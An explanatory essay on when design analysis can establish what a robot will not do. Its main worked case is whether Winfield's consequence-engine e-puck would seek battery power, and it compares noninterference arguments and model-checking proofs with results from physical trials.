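# Predicting a Machine's Limits from Its Design: When Analysis Can Replace a Risky Test

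## What is the difference between knowing a machine from its design and knowing it from tests?

Design analysis means working out what a machine will or will not do from a description of its parts, program and intended working conditions, without running it. Testing means running the machine and recording what happens. Engineers use both on almost everything they make, but the two rest on different assumptions. The difference matters most for claims about what a machine will *not* do, because nobody can test it in every situation it might meet.

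A small wheeled robot has a sensor that detects holes in the floor and a program that steers around them. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a similar robot that also simulates each possible action before it moves. The simpler robot runs on a battery, but nothing in its program concerns the battery. The program doesn't take the charge level as an input and has no routine for finding a charger. Most people who hear these facts say the robot won't go and recharge when its battery runs low, even though they haven't seen it move. They are probably right, but explaining what justifies their answer takes some work.

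A robot's design specification, its implementation and its environment are three separate things. The specification describes the robot's sensors, its actuators (the motors and other parts that act on the world), its program and the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The implementation is the physical object, with its own solder joints, worn tyres and whichever version of the program somebody last loaded. The environment is everything outside the robot that affects it or that it affects, such as the floor, the holes, the light and the people walking past. In her textbook *The Robotics Primer*, Matarić (2007) counts only machines that sense and act in the physical world as robots. She excludes simulated robots because simulations are never as complex as the real thing. The same caution applies to reasoning from a specification, which also simplifies the real machine.

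The reason the hole-avoiding robot does not recharge itself must lie in its particular design, not in its simplicity alone, because a robot at least as simple did recharge. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built this wheeled "tortoise" around the 1940s. As Matarić describes it, it had one light sensor, one bump sensor, three motors and a circuit with two vacuum tubes, and its behaviours included recharging its battery.

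### Three ways to predict the same robot

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of how people predict what a machine will do. He used a chess-playing computer as his example and distinguished three "stances" that someone might adopt toward it. All three can also be used to predict the robot's behavior.

From the physical stance, the predictor uses the object's actual physical state and the laws of nature. If the battery holds 20 watt-hours and the robot draws 10 watts, the robot will stop in about two hours. This calculation does not use the robot's program. A predictor must also take this stance to foresee a breakdown, such as a hole sensor missing the next hole because its lens has cracked.

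A predictor who takes the design stance relies on what each part is for and assumes that it works as intended. When the sensor registers a hole ahead, the steering routine will turn the wheels and the robot will go around the hole. It will do the same when the battery is low, because the routine doesn't use the charge level. Dennett points out that the predictor can work at different levels of detail, treating whole routines as the smallest parts or going down to transistors and switches. At any level, the prediction comes true only if the machine performs as designed.

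The intentional stance adds a second assumption, that the design is good. The predictor ascribes information and goals to the machine and works out the rational move. If the robot "knows" about the hole and "wants" to reach the far wall, the predictor expects it to pass the hole on the shorter side. Dennett argued that this method often works, without claiming that a chess computer really has beliefs. For the best chess programs of 1971, he argued, it was the only method that worked, because those programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design.

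The intentional stance can mislead someone predicting what the robot will do when its battery runs low. Someone who thinks of the robot as a sensible driver will expect it to stop for power, as a driver with a long way to go and a nearly empty tank stops for fuel. Dennett's more careful version bases the prediction on the information and goals the system has, and this robot has no information about its battery. But the predictor learns that from the design. Dennett also supposes that creatures on another planet would not normally desire their own destruction, because natural selection would have shaped them to survive. The robot has no such ancestry, so if its makers left out a routine for finding power, nothing else in its history is likely to have put one in.

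### Guessing the mechanism from the behaviour

Now suppose nobody has the specification, and an observer has to work out the robot's limits by watching it. In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued that inferring a mechanism from its behaviour is much harder than building a mechanism that produces that behaviour. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention.

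Braitenberg's Vehicle 2 is a simple example. *From Bricks To Brains* (Dawson, 2010) describes it as having a sensor and a motor on each side, with each motor's speed directly proportional to the reading of one sensor. If the sensors respond to light and each drives the motor on its own side, a lamp to the left gives the left sensor the higher reading. The left motor then runs faster, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the two wires are crossed, the same lamp speeds up the right motor instead, so the vehicle turns left and accelerates toward the lamp. Teaching notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg as expecting a spectator to call the first version a "coward" and the second "aggressive", but someone with the wiring diagram can explain both movements without those words.

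The spectator is worse off partly because people tend to overestimate how complicated a mechanism is when they have only its behaviour to go on. Dawson illustrates this with a looping path that a robot drew on paper. The robot had two sensors and was following a lamp that somebody was moving about. An analyst could reproduce the path with a long program of moves and turns, but that program would put all the complexity inside the robot, when most of it was in the movement of the lamp. The program would also keep drawing the same loops after somebody switched the lamp off.

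A deeper difficulty is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, studied a robot whose mechanism they already knew. Their version of Vehicle 2 was a Lego robot whose two ultrasonic "eyes" stimulated a network of living cortical neurons grown in a dish. An algorithm used the order in which eight chosen neurons first fired to work out which side the nearest obstacle was on, then steered the robot away. The robot avoided obstacles without error for 1,500 seconds. The researchers then took the position of a neurophysiologist who wrongly believed that the information lay in the network's total firing rate, regardless of which neurons fired. They trained a standard statistical classifier on firing rates alone, and it identified the correct eye about 90 per cent of the time on data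 it had not seen.

By the usual standards that would count as strong support for the firing-rate theory, but the theory was false of this machine. This is a single odd set-up, as the researchers admit, and a patient observer might have noticed that 90 per cent is less than the robot's own perfect record. It still matters for claims about limits, because an account can fit the observed cases well and be wrong about the mechanism, and then there is no particular reason to trust it about unobserved cases.

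Braitenberg's law concerns finding a machine's mechanism, however, and knowing the mechanism is not the same as knowing everything the machine will do. His Vehicle 4a differs from the earlier ones only in that motor speed rises with the stimulus up to a point and then falls, yet he warned readers that they would have a hard time imagining the variety of its behaviour. The University of Sussex notes call such behaviour impossible to predict without running the vehicle, which seems too strong, since the philosopher Jeff Yoshimi and the mathematician Scott Hotton have worked out the vehicles' meandering and spiralling paths mathematically. Their analysis took 250 pages, compared with 32 for Braitenberg's own introduction to the vehicles, according to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024). Even mathematics may not be enough for some of the later vehicles,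 because their behaviour could be chaotic in the technical sense, and so unpredictable in the long run, as Shalizi notes in the 1997 review *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*.

It is often much easier to tell what a machine will never do than to predict where it will go. A limit can be obvious from the design even when nobody could calculate the machine's actual behaviour, so the difficulty of foreseeing a two-motor toy's movements is not in itself a reason to distrust the prediction about the hole-avoiding robot's battery. Nobody needs the 250 pages to know that Vehicle 4a will not pick up a cup, since all it has is two motors that drive it about. Similarly, the designers of Dennett's chess computer could not predict its next move, but they knew that its output would be a move printed on paper.

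### Cannot, will not, and tries and fails

"The robot won't recharge" could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

It could mean that the robot *cannot* recharge because it lacks the physical means. Perhaps its battery sits in a sealed case with no socket, charging contacts or coil for wireless charging. The evidence for this is an inventory of the hardware together with some physics. A new program would not remove the limit. The claim could be wrong if the inventory missed a means of recharging, including outside help, such as a person opening the case with a screwdriver.

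It could mean that the robot *will not* recharge. It has charging contacts and wheels that could carry it to a charger, but its control system never selects that action. Establishing this requires examining the program and everything that feeds into it, and showing that no combination of inputs would send the robot to the charger. An inventory of the hardware isn't enough. The limit is only guaranteed while the program stays the same. Everyday speech doesn't clearly separate this claim from the previous one. Winfield told Elektor, an electronics magazine, that his simple robots "can not choose" because they are hard-wired to behave as they do. This describes their control, and their motors might well be capable of other things.

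A "will not" claim should specify whether it covers only what the robot selects or anything that happens to it or because of it. Suppose the building has charging plates set into the floor. The robot might roll over one while steering round a hole and pick up some charge, although nothing in its control selected recharging. The claim that it will not recharge would then be true only if it was about what the robot selects. This distinction hardly matters for a battery, but it matters a good deal when the event is a harm, because a robot whose program never selects knocking a person down the stairs can still do so by reversing into them.

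The remaining possibility is that the robot *tries and fails*. Its program sends it to the charger when the battery is low, but the charger stands on a ramp and the wheels slip. The program is evidence that the robot tries, but whether it fails depends on things such as grip, slope, weight and motor power, which are hard to get from a description. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* (2001), a set of Brown University course notes, points out that a program can set the voltage to a motor but not the robot's speed, which also depends on friction, load and incline, and that the robot cannot even sense many of these. Claims that a robot will fail usually include a degree or a probability (for example, that it fails on nine attempts out of ten), and people normally support them by running the machine. Dawson describes a student who built two light-seeking robots and mounted a lamp on the back of one so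 that the other would follow it closely. The plan was reasonable on paper, but when she ran the robots, they interacted in complicated ways and never formed a convoy, even after she built more powerful lights.

An observer who finds a robot with a flat battery cannot tell whether it cannot recharge because it lacks charging contacts, will not recharge because it lacks the routine, or tried and failed to climb the ramp. These cases call for different remedies and last for different lengths of time. Fitting contacts ends a "cannot" but not a "will not", which a software update can end overnight. An inability claim is a claim that a system cannot do something or will never choose to do it, so it does not cover "tries and fails". That case is less reliable as a limit, since the robot is still trying and may succeed on a drier day.

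### The argument and its three premises

The case for saying that the hole-avoiding robot will not recharge can now take an explicit form:

1. *Completeness premise.* The specification lists every input, output and influence that matters to whether the robot recharges.
2. *Fidelity premise.* The robot was built, and runs, as specified.
3. *Environment premise.* The world behaves as the analysis assumes.
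4. *Derivation.* Under the specification and those assumptions about the world, nothing leads to recharging.

Therefore the robot will not recharge.

Let *B* be the set of all behaviours that the specification allows in the assumed environment, and let *b* be what the real robot does. The derivation shows that no member of *B* includes recharging, and the three premises together guarantee that *b* is a member of *B*, so *b* does not include recharging. The analyst does not need to know which member of *B* will occur, or even to describe *B* exactly. It is enough to show that no behaviour in some larger set containing *B* includes recharging. For a robot with a sealed battery, "every possible sequence of wheel movements" is such a set, and describing it takes no calculation.

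Another person can check the reasoning in the derivation step by step, but the premises are claims about the world, and rereading the specification will not confirm them. Either the derivation or the premises can be wrong on their own, so when the machine behaves unexpectedly, it is useful to know which failed.

Fidelity fails when the machine doesn't match its description, for example because a wire has come loose or dirt covers the sensor. Dennett made every prediction from the design stance conditional on fidelity. Completeness can fail even when every part works. According to the Brown University notes, the speed a motor reaches can depend on the state of the batteries, so a weak battery may make the hole-avoiding robot turn more slowly and perhaps clip the edge of a hole. This influence runs through the wiring, and no line of the program takes the battery level as an input. An analyst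 whose specification consisted only of the program could therefore wrongly conclude that the battery has no effect on steering. The environment premise fails when the world differs from what the analyst assumed, for example when somebody polishes the floor or installs charging plates in it.

A test of the finished robot needs none of these premises to show, for example, that it drove past a charger with its battery nearly flat. The robot being tested already includes any fault or influence that its description omits, and it runs on a real floor. The assumptions come in when someone extends the result to another floor, an older battery or the thousandth hour of use. A record of past runs does not by itself show why the robot behaved as it did or whether the reason will still hold. Design analysis does supply a reason, but someone has to check the three premises, mostly by measuring: comparing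 the wiring with the drawing, confirming which program is loaded, running the motors on a weak battery, and looking at the floor.

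## What can be said in advance about a robot built to avoid holes but not to manage its energy?

The imaginary hole-avoiding robot took only a few sentences to describe. The robot that Winfield and colleagues built in 2014 is a harder case, because it simulates the results of its possible actions and chooses among the actions by how dangerous those results look. People readily expect such a machine to have general good sense. Its makers named it robot A after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose laws of robotics require a robot to protect people, and to protect itself when the two don't conflict.

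Robot A's published design supports a firm prediction that it will not look for power when its battery runs low. Winfield and colleagues did not test this, and their paper does not mention the battery or a charger. The prediction is only as reliable as the paper's description of the design.

### What goes into the choice

Robot A is an e-puck, a two-wheeled robot about seven centimetres across. *The e-puck, a Robot Designed for Education in Engineering* (Mondada, Bonani and colleagues, 2009) presents it as a robot for teaching university students. Winfield and colleagues ran theirs in a 220 by 180 centimetre arena. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and a second e-puck, robot H, stood in for a human who might fall into it.

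Much of what controls robot A is outside its body. Its onboard computer was too small to run the simulator, so a laptop ran it and sent instructions over WiFi. A motion-tracking system supplied each robot's position and heading by following reflective markers on top of the robots. The only onboard sensors robot A used were infrared proximity sensors, which detect nearby obstacles. An analyst who treated the plastic body as the whole machine would leave out the laptop, which does most of the choosing, and the completeness premise would fail from the start. The laptop doesn't run on the robot's battery, so it could go on working out robot A's best move after robot A had run out of power.

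Robot A has four built-in sub-actions: drive straight at a given speed, steer away from obstacles using the infrared sensors, move to a given point, and stop. An action is a sequence of these sub-actions. The laptop chooses an action by running the consequence engine, the part of robot A that simulates each possible action and scores its outcome before the robot moves. It repeats this every half second, starting from the latest tracked positions.

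The half-second cycle limits how many actions the engine can simulate. The simulator runs at about 600 times real speed, so it can cover about 300 seconds of movement in half a second. Winfield and colleagues chose to simulate each action for 10 seconds, which leaves room for about 30 actions. They chose 30 possible destinations for robot A, arranged in a six-by-five grid over a one-metre square around the hole and the goal. Some of these points lie inside the hole.

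### How the scores decide

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring using a smaller example with only four actions. A robot and a human are both approaching a hole. Each action gets one danger score for the robot and one for the human, where 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
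| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The two bump at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule for choosing actions returns those that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it returns whichever actions are least dangerous to the human.

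The human's scores in the table are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They are not all equal, so the second branch applies and selects the action with the lowest score, "ahead right". The robot could have scored 0 by turning left or standing still, but the second branch does not use the robot's scores. The robot therefore accepts a collision to keep the human out of the hole.

Without the human, turning right no longer causes a collision, so its danger to the robot drops to 0. The first branch applies because there is nobody to protect, and it returns "ahead left", "ahead right" and "stand still". These tie at 0, and the table does not determine which the robot should do.

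In the working robot the goal settles it. Winfield and colleagues scored each grid point with what roboticists call a potential function, a formula that assigns every place a value so that the robot can head for the better ones. In outline, the cost of heading for a point *p* was

cost(*p*) = distance from *p* to the goal + penalty if the simulated robot A enters the hole + rescue term.

The rescue term is zero until the simulation shows another robot in danger, and then it strongly favours points near that robot. Winfield and colleagues do not publish the numerical weights, but the argument about the battery doesn't depend on them.

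Suppose someone added a fifth row to the table, "drive to the charger", and the way there is clear. The danger to the robot is 0, and the danger to the human is 10, because the robot is no longer in position to block the human's path. With the human present, the robot would choose "ahead right" over this action. Without the human, the action joins the tie at 0, and distance to the goal breaks the tie. The numbers in the new row are the same whether the battery is full or nearly empty. The danger scale also stops at 0, so the robot can't get a better score for having charged its battery.

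### Where the battery level goes

Robot A probably has a way to measure its battery, so the lack of one probably doesn't explain all this. Liu and Winfield's *Open-hardware e-puck Linux extension board for experimental swarm robotics research* describes the add-on computer board that robot A carried. The board handles high-level control, while the e-puck's original processor handles the motors and most of the sensors. The two processors regularly exchange a fixed block of numbers. The block sent to the board contains the infrared readings, the accelerometer and microphone values, the number of steps each motor has made and the battery level.

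A computer on the robot receives a reading of the battery's charge, and a programmer could have made use of it with a few extra lines of code. A list of the hardware therefore would not establish that the robot can't manage its energy. That limit follows from the published method for choosing actions, because no step in it uses the reading. The consequence engine starts from tracked positions and scores simulated movement for holes, collisions and distance to the goal. The avoidance routine on the robot responds to the infrared sensors.

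An old battery reading could still matter if the robot stored it and acted on it later, but Winfield and colleagues describe the controller as stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one decision to the next. Winfield, Blum and Liu likewise call the robot "in effect, memoryless" in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, their slides for a 2015 workshop.

The argument is short once it is in symbols. Let *x* stand for everything the choice depends on: the positions and headings of the robots, the location of the hole, the goal and the infrared readings. Let *c* be the battery's charge. In the published design the chosen action *a* is a function of *x* alone:

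*a* = π(*x*)

If two runs reach the same *x*, one with a full battery (*c*₁) and the other with a nearly empty one (*c*₂), the robot chooses π(*x*) in both, because the charge is not an input to π. If the program breaks ties at random, each action has the same probability in both runs. The same argument applies to a robot with memory if *x* is replaced by the whole history of *x*, provided that history contains no battery readings.

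Making π more capable would not change this. The engine would return the same answer for both batteries even if it simulated thirty thousand actions instead of thirty.

Adding a battery to the simulation would not be enough either. The simulation looks only 10 seconds ahead, so it would predict a working battery after every action until the robot was within 10 seconds of stopping. By then, robot A could only reach a charger within a metre, the farthest it can travel in that time. Looking an hour ahead would take the simulator six seconds for each action, twelve times the length of the whole decision cycle. A designer who wanted robot A to recharge would do better to add a separate penalty for low charge.

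### The same idea in computer security

Computer security researchers have a precise definition for this kind of independence, which they call *noninterference*. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models* to state what it means for information not to flow where it shouldn't. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

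Their formal version describes a machine that receives commands from several users and shows each user some output. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, and let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence after someone has struck out every command that came from group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with user *u* if, for every possible *w*,

output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *P*(*w*).

A user who always sees the same thing whether or not *G* acted can learn nothing about *G* from the machine. This is a claim about a limit because it must hold "for every possible *w*". There are infinitely many command sequences, so no list of completed tests could cover them all.

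Goguen and Meseguer allowed processes and variables to take the place of users, so the battery can be the "user" whose influence is in question. Its "commands" are the rises and falls in its charge, and the output is robot A's series of actions. If we delete every change in charge from a record of the control program's inputs during a run, but leave the positions, headings and infrared readings as they were, the program will produce the same actions as it did from the original record.

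Checking every possible history one at a time would never end. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a theorem, originally due to Goguen and Meseguer, that replaces the task with three checks on single steps. To apply it to robot A, call two states of the machine "alike" if they differ only in battery charge. The checks are then:

1. Alike states lead to the same choice.
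2. A change in charge moves the machine only to a state alike to the one it was in.
3. Any other event, applied to two alike states, produces two states that are still alike.

If all three conditions hold, the battery never interferes with the robot's choices, however long the run. They hold for the control program when it works from a fixed record of sensor readings, but the third fails for the complete robot. The same wheel command may move a robot with a weak battery less far than one with a fresh battery, so two robots that began in alike states can end up in different places.

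### What a weak battery does change

As with the simpler robot, then, a weak battery can affect what robot A does without being an input to its program. Write the robot's next situation as

*x*(next) = *f*(*x*, *a*, *c*)

where *f* is the physics of the robot and the floor. Charge affects movement, movement changes the positions that the tracking system reports, and those positions go into the next choice.

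An e-puck has stepper motors, which turn by a fixed angle with each electrical pulse, so a weak battery would be more likely to make them miss steps than to slow them smoothly. Either way, the robot would fall behind. Suppose, for illustration, that robot A normally covers 10 centimetres a second and that a failing battery halves this. After four seconds, robot A has travelled 20 centimetres instead of 40, while robot H, at 7 centimetres a second, has travelled 28 in both cases. Robot A may be close enough to head robot H off with a fresh battery but not with a weak one, and the engine may pick a different grid point in each case.

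The weak robot may also wrongly predict whether a rescue will succeed. Winfield and colleagues describe no way to match the simulated robot A's speed to that of a real one slowed by a low battery. The engine receives robot A's true position every half second, but it could still simulate the next stretch at full speed. The rescue might then fail because of the battery, and an observer who compared the two runs would be right to say that the battery had changed the robot's behaviour.

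Strict noninterference is therefore false of the whole robot, and a more careful claim has to replace it. Rushby studied such policies under the name *channel control*, which let one part of a system influence another only by a stated route. In his main example, an encryption device, messages enter on one side in plain text and leave on the other for a public network. The plain-text side has to influence the network side for any message to get through, but the policy allows this only through the encryption unit or through a bypass that carries the addresses.

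For robot A, the corresponding claim is that charge influences choice only through what happens to the robot's body and sensors. Rushby adds that what the components on the permitted route must do is a separate problem, and the same is true here. Knowing that the influence goes through position doesn't rule out that it does harm or steers the robot to a charger, so we also have to check the scores. No term in a grid point's score refers to a charger, so being near one doesn't make a point more attractive, wherever the weak robot is.

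This also gives "seeking power" a definite meaning. If we move a charging plate set flush into the arena floor from one corner to another while keeping everything in *x* the same, a robot that seeks power will change its choices to follow the plate, but Robot A's choices will stay the same.

A charger that stands up from the floor is a slightly different case, because the infrared sensors would detect it. Robot A would steer around it, as it would around an empty box of the same size and surface. The charger's location would affect the robot's behaviour only as any obstacle's location does, and the effect would be to keep the robot away from the charger.

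The battery's charge could also affect robot A's choice through the person who sets its goal, which an analyst could easily miss. That person may be watching a battery indicator. If they see that the charge is low and set the goal to the charger's position, the charge has influenced the choice through *x* without any fault in the program. Goguen and Meseguer noted that users can presumably get information outside the system, and that their model doesn't attempt to describe this. The prediction about robot A must therefore assume that nobody is choosing its goals with the battery in mind.

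### When it will stop, and where

An analyst can tell from the design that robot A will not seek power, but needs physical facts to predict how long it will run. According to *e-puck Robot Specifications*, from the robot's seller, GCtronic, the standard battery stores 5 watt-hours and lasts about three hours, which implies an average draw of roughly 1.7 watts.

Robot A also had to power its extra board and a WiFi card. Here is an illustrative calculation, not a measurement. If the board and card together drew another 1.5 watts, the total would be about 3.2 watts, and the battery would last

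5 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1.6 hours.

The estimated running time depends on the battery. GCtronic also lists a model from 2013 to 2016 with a capacity of 1,600 milliamp-hours. At 3.7 volts, a usual figure for a lithium-ion cell, that battery would hold about 5.9 watt-hours, enough for nearly 1.9 hours. Battery wear or a lot of standing still would also change the estimate.

Published figures can also be wrong. Winfield and colleagues list robot A's maximum speed as 1.0 metre per second, but they also say it can travel at most 1 metre in 10 seconds, which implies a tenth of that speed. GCtronic gives the e-puck's top speed as 15 centimetres per second, so the lower figure is much more believable. Someone who relied on the higher figure would expect robot A to cross the length of the arena in about two seconds, when it would take about twenty-two. That mistake would ruin a prediction of where the robot will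 be when the battery dies, but it wouldn't affect the prediction that the robot won't seek power, which doesn't depend on speed.

The experiments don't help with either prediction. The two runs that Winfield and colleagues illustrate step by step ended after about 15 and 21 seconds, a tiny fraction of even the shorter battery life. Runs that short could not have shown what robot A does when its charge gets low.

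An ordinary e-puck also has no way to recharge itself. According to the instructions in GCtronic's *e-puck*, a person removes the battery and puts it on a separate charger board, where a full charge takes up to four hours. Robot A as built therefore could not recharge even if it were programmed to try. The imagined charging plate removes this physical obstacle, assuming someone has also fitted matching contacts under the robot.

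With the plate and contacts in place, robot A could charge by accident, as the simpler robot could. If the experimenters put the plate under the goal, robot A would park on it at the end of every successful run. It would not have learned to manage its battery, but anybody watching would have good reason to think it had until someone moved the plate.

### What an observer would expect instead

Someone who had watched the robots but hadn't read the paper would have seen robot A repeatedly go around the hole and leave its path to head off robot H. They might reasonably conclude that robot A looks after itself but puts others first. Winfield similarly wrote in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that the robot "appears to implement" Asimov's first and third laws. The third law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other laws.

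Winfield added that he wasn't claiming the robot was ethical in any formal sense. But an observer who took "protects its own existence" literally would also expect the robot to keep away from fire and water, and certainly not to let its battery run out. That observer would wrongly expect robot A to break off and find the charging plate.

Watching the robot avoid a hole gives an observer no evidence that it will also look after its battery. The robot might avoid the hole because it preserves itself, or because it keeps out of one marked square on the way to its goal. Both explanations predict the avoidance equally well, so even seeing it a hundred times doesn't change their relative odds. They differ in what they predict when the battery runs low, which the observer has never seen.

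Scott Alexander explored this mistake in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). His imaginary robot moves forward, scans with a camera and fires a laser at any area of the image where blue passes a certain threshold. Someone watching would wrongly conclude that its purpose is to rid the world of blue things. When Alexander puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram every time it enters, with no effect. A machine with that purpose would destroy the projector.

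Alexander also fits a lens over the camera that swaps the colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it fires at yellow things. Nothing in its program concerns protecting its camera or correcting for a new lens, just as nothing in robot A's program concerns its charge. Alexander then supposes that the robot has a separate module with human-level intelligence that understands what a hologram is. The robot keeps shooting as before, because the module isn't connected to the laser. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it carries out its program and that the goal of reducing blue belonged at most to the people who built it.

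That description fits robot A less well. Alexander's robot reacts to a colour without working out what its laser will achieve, whereas robot A compares predicted results and will take a different path if its programmers move the software hole. In a comment under the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a closer match, a robot that behaves like Alexander's but does so by planning. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn another colour, and prefers outcomes with fewer blue cells. Dai asked what such a robot "actually wants", given that the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells. Another commenter suggested that it wants whatever action leaves the fewest blue cells according to its current model.

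It is reasonable to say that robot A aims to stay out of the hole, reach its goal and keep robot H safe, as long as these phrases refer to quantities in its model. People who describe it this way will predict its behavior correctly in many situations, including new ones, such as a different starting position. They go wrong when they give the robot a goal that covers things its model leaves out. For example, they might replace "stays out of the hole" with "stays in working order", but the engine computes the first and has no representation of the second.

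The model leaves out a great deal besides the battery. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that because they programmed the world model in advance, robot A "is unable to respond to environmental changes". They must mean changes to the fixed parts of the scene, since the robot tracks the other robots' movements. Winfield explained in the Robohub article that they simply told the robot where the hole was.

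The phrase "a robot built to avoid holes" overstates what Robot A can do, because it avoids only one square, whose position its makers supplied. Its infrared sensors register objects up to about 6 centimetres away, and nothing in the published design uses them to detect a drop in the floor. If someone cut a real pit elsewhere in the arena without changing the program, the engine would give driving into it a danger score of 0.

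## How is such a limit proved, and do experiments agree?

The claim about the battery needed only a short argument, because robot A's choices don't depend on its charge. Claims about the hole are harder to prove, because every choice the robot makes depends on the hole's position, and the outcome also depends on where the people in the arena go. To show that nobody will ever fall in, an analyst has to consider every sequence of moves that the robot and the people could make, and there are usually far too many to check by hand.

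Model checking automates this work by having a computer examine every possible run of a finite model to see whether a stated property always holds. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies it to a small version of the hole experiment, so we can compare the paper's proofs with physical trials of much the same scenario.

### Searching every run

A model checker can search only a finite number of situations, but a robot can stand at infinitely many points in a real arena. Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid, with the hole in the centre square. The robot and two proxy humans started in a column along one side. At each time step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

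Even if all three could stand anywhere, there would be only 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 ways to place them. In outline, the search goes like this:

1. Check the property in the starting position.
2. List everything that could happen next. The program determines the robot's move, but each human may step or stay, which gives four possibilities.
3. Follow one possibility, checking the property at every step, until the run ends or reaches a situation that the search has already covered.
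4. Go back to the latest possibility not yet followed, and follow that one.
5. Stop when none are left, or when some situation breaks the property.

If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for every run of the model. That includes runs that never end, because in a finite model an endless run must keep returning to situations already checked. If the search finds a violation, the tool reports the moves that led to it.

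The result would be the same if the humans moved 1 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, because a claim that something never happens depends only on which moves are possible.

Dennis and colleagues used a tool called AJPF, which works through all the ways a Java program can run. *Safe-ROS* (2025), a paper on robots for safety-critical work, distinguishes this from traditional model checking, which examines an abstract model of the system. Checking the program itself avoids mistakes in translating it into a model. But robot A's program was in Python, so Dennis and colleagues had to write a new one in Java. The new program also chose actions a little differently. It ruled out actions that were worse for the humans, then those worse for the robot, whereas robot A added up weighted scores.

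### What the search proved

Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because in their model humans sometimes do. In one such case, human 2 is beside the hole and will fall in at its next step. The hole is directly between the robot and the human, so the robot would fall in before it reached the human.

The robot's own first move leads to this position. Neither human has moved yet, so the robot can't tell that they are in danger, and it goes to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal. Dennis and colleagues call this an artefact of their set-up. They also list a more general limitation. Because the engine simulates one action at a time, it can't recognise when an action will leave it with only bad options. The move to the far corner looks like an example.

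They proved the narrower claim that a human in danger never falls in if the robot has a safe path to that human. This held for both humans, which is surprising because the robot might have had to choose between them when both stepped towards the hole at once. But whenever that happened, the hole was between the robot and human 2, so the robot had no safe path to human 2 and the claim didn't apply. The proof is valid, but its result depends a good deal on the robot's position.

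To get a result that didn't depend on the grid, Dennis and colleagues also checked the consequence engine on its own. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored every one. The engine never selected an action predicted to result in the human falling into the hole unless all four actions had that predicted outcome.

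This result is expected, since a fall has a worse danger score than a collision. The search also confirms that the program applies the scores correctly. This check is useful because a programmer can easily make a mistake when coding even a simple rule.

A companion result shows that the engine selects an action that drops the *robot* into the hole only if every alternative drops the human in, drops the robot in or involves the human in a collision. So if the only alternative were a gentle bump with a person, the robot would drive into the hole. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't treat a disaster for the robot as worse than a minor harm to a human. This may not matter for a cheap e-puck, but it would matter to someone building a more expensive robot.

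All of these results about the engine concern *predicted* outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an action is safe, the engine can choose that action and a human can fall in, even though the proof is correct.

### What the robots did

In the first trial by Winfield and colleagues, robot A was alone, and a straight course to its goal would have taken it into the hole. It went around every time. In the next trial, robot H, standing in for a human, headed for the hole. Robot A saved it in every run by coming close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away. Winfield and colleagues plotted several runs of each trial but did not say how many there were.

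They then added another proxy human, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, robot A rescued only one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14 (Winfield, 2014, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*). It therefore rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs.

To get comparable figures for the grid, Dennis and colleagues exported their model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely an event is. Human 1 never fell into the hole, and human 2 fell in with a probability of exactly 0.71875. This figure follows from the model's assumptions, including the 50 per cent chance of each human moving, and would generally change if that chance did. The 58 per cent, by contrast, is an estimate from observed runs.

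| With two proxy humans | Grid model | Physical trials (33 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither falls in | 28% | 9% (3 runs) |
| One falls in | 72% | 48% (16 runs) |
| Both fall in | 0% | 42% (14 runs) |

The comparison is rough, partly because a human in the grid may stay out of the hole just by standing still. But the last row is enough to show that the grid misrepresents the arena. Both humans fell in during 14 physical runs, and even one such run would have been enough, because it is impossible in the model for both to fall in.

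Dennis and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can reach any point in a single time step. A real e-puck needs several seconds and may arrive too late. The proxy humans in the grid also moved or stayed still at random at each step, while the physical ones headed steadily for the hole and differed only slightly in when they started and which way they pointed. Finally, the robot's fixed first move in the grid always worked against human 2, whereas the physical trial was meant to favour neither human.

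### Dithering and luck

Winfield found the reason for the 14 failures by watching the videos. Robot A would start towards one proxy human, detect that the other was in danger and turn towards it instead, losing so much time that it saved neither. He called this dithering. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) traces it to the decision cycle, which lets the robot change its decision every half second. Nothing in the memoryless controller makes the robot finish a rescue it has begun. Dithering can't cause these failures in the grid, where the robot arrives in the same step it sets off.

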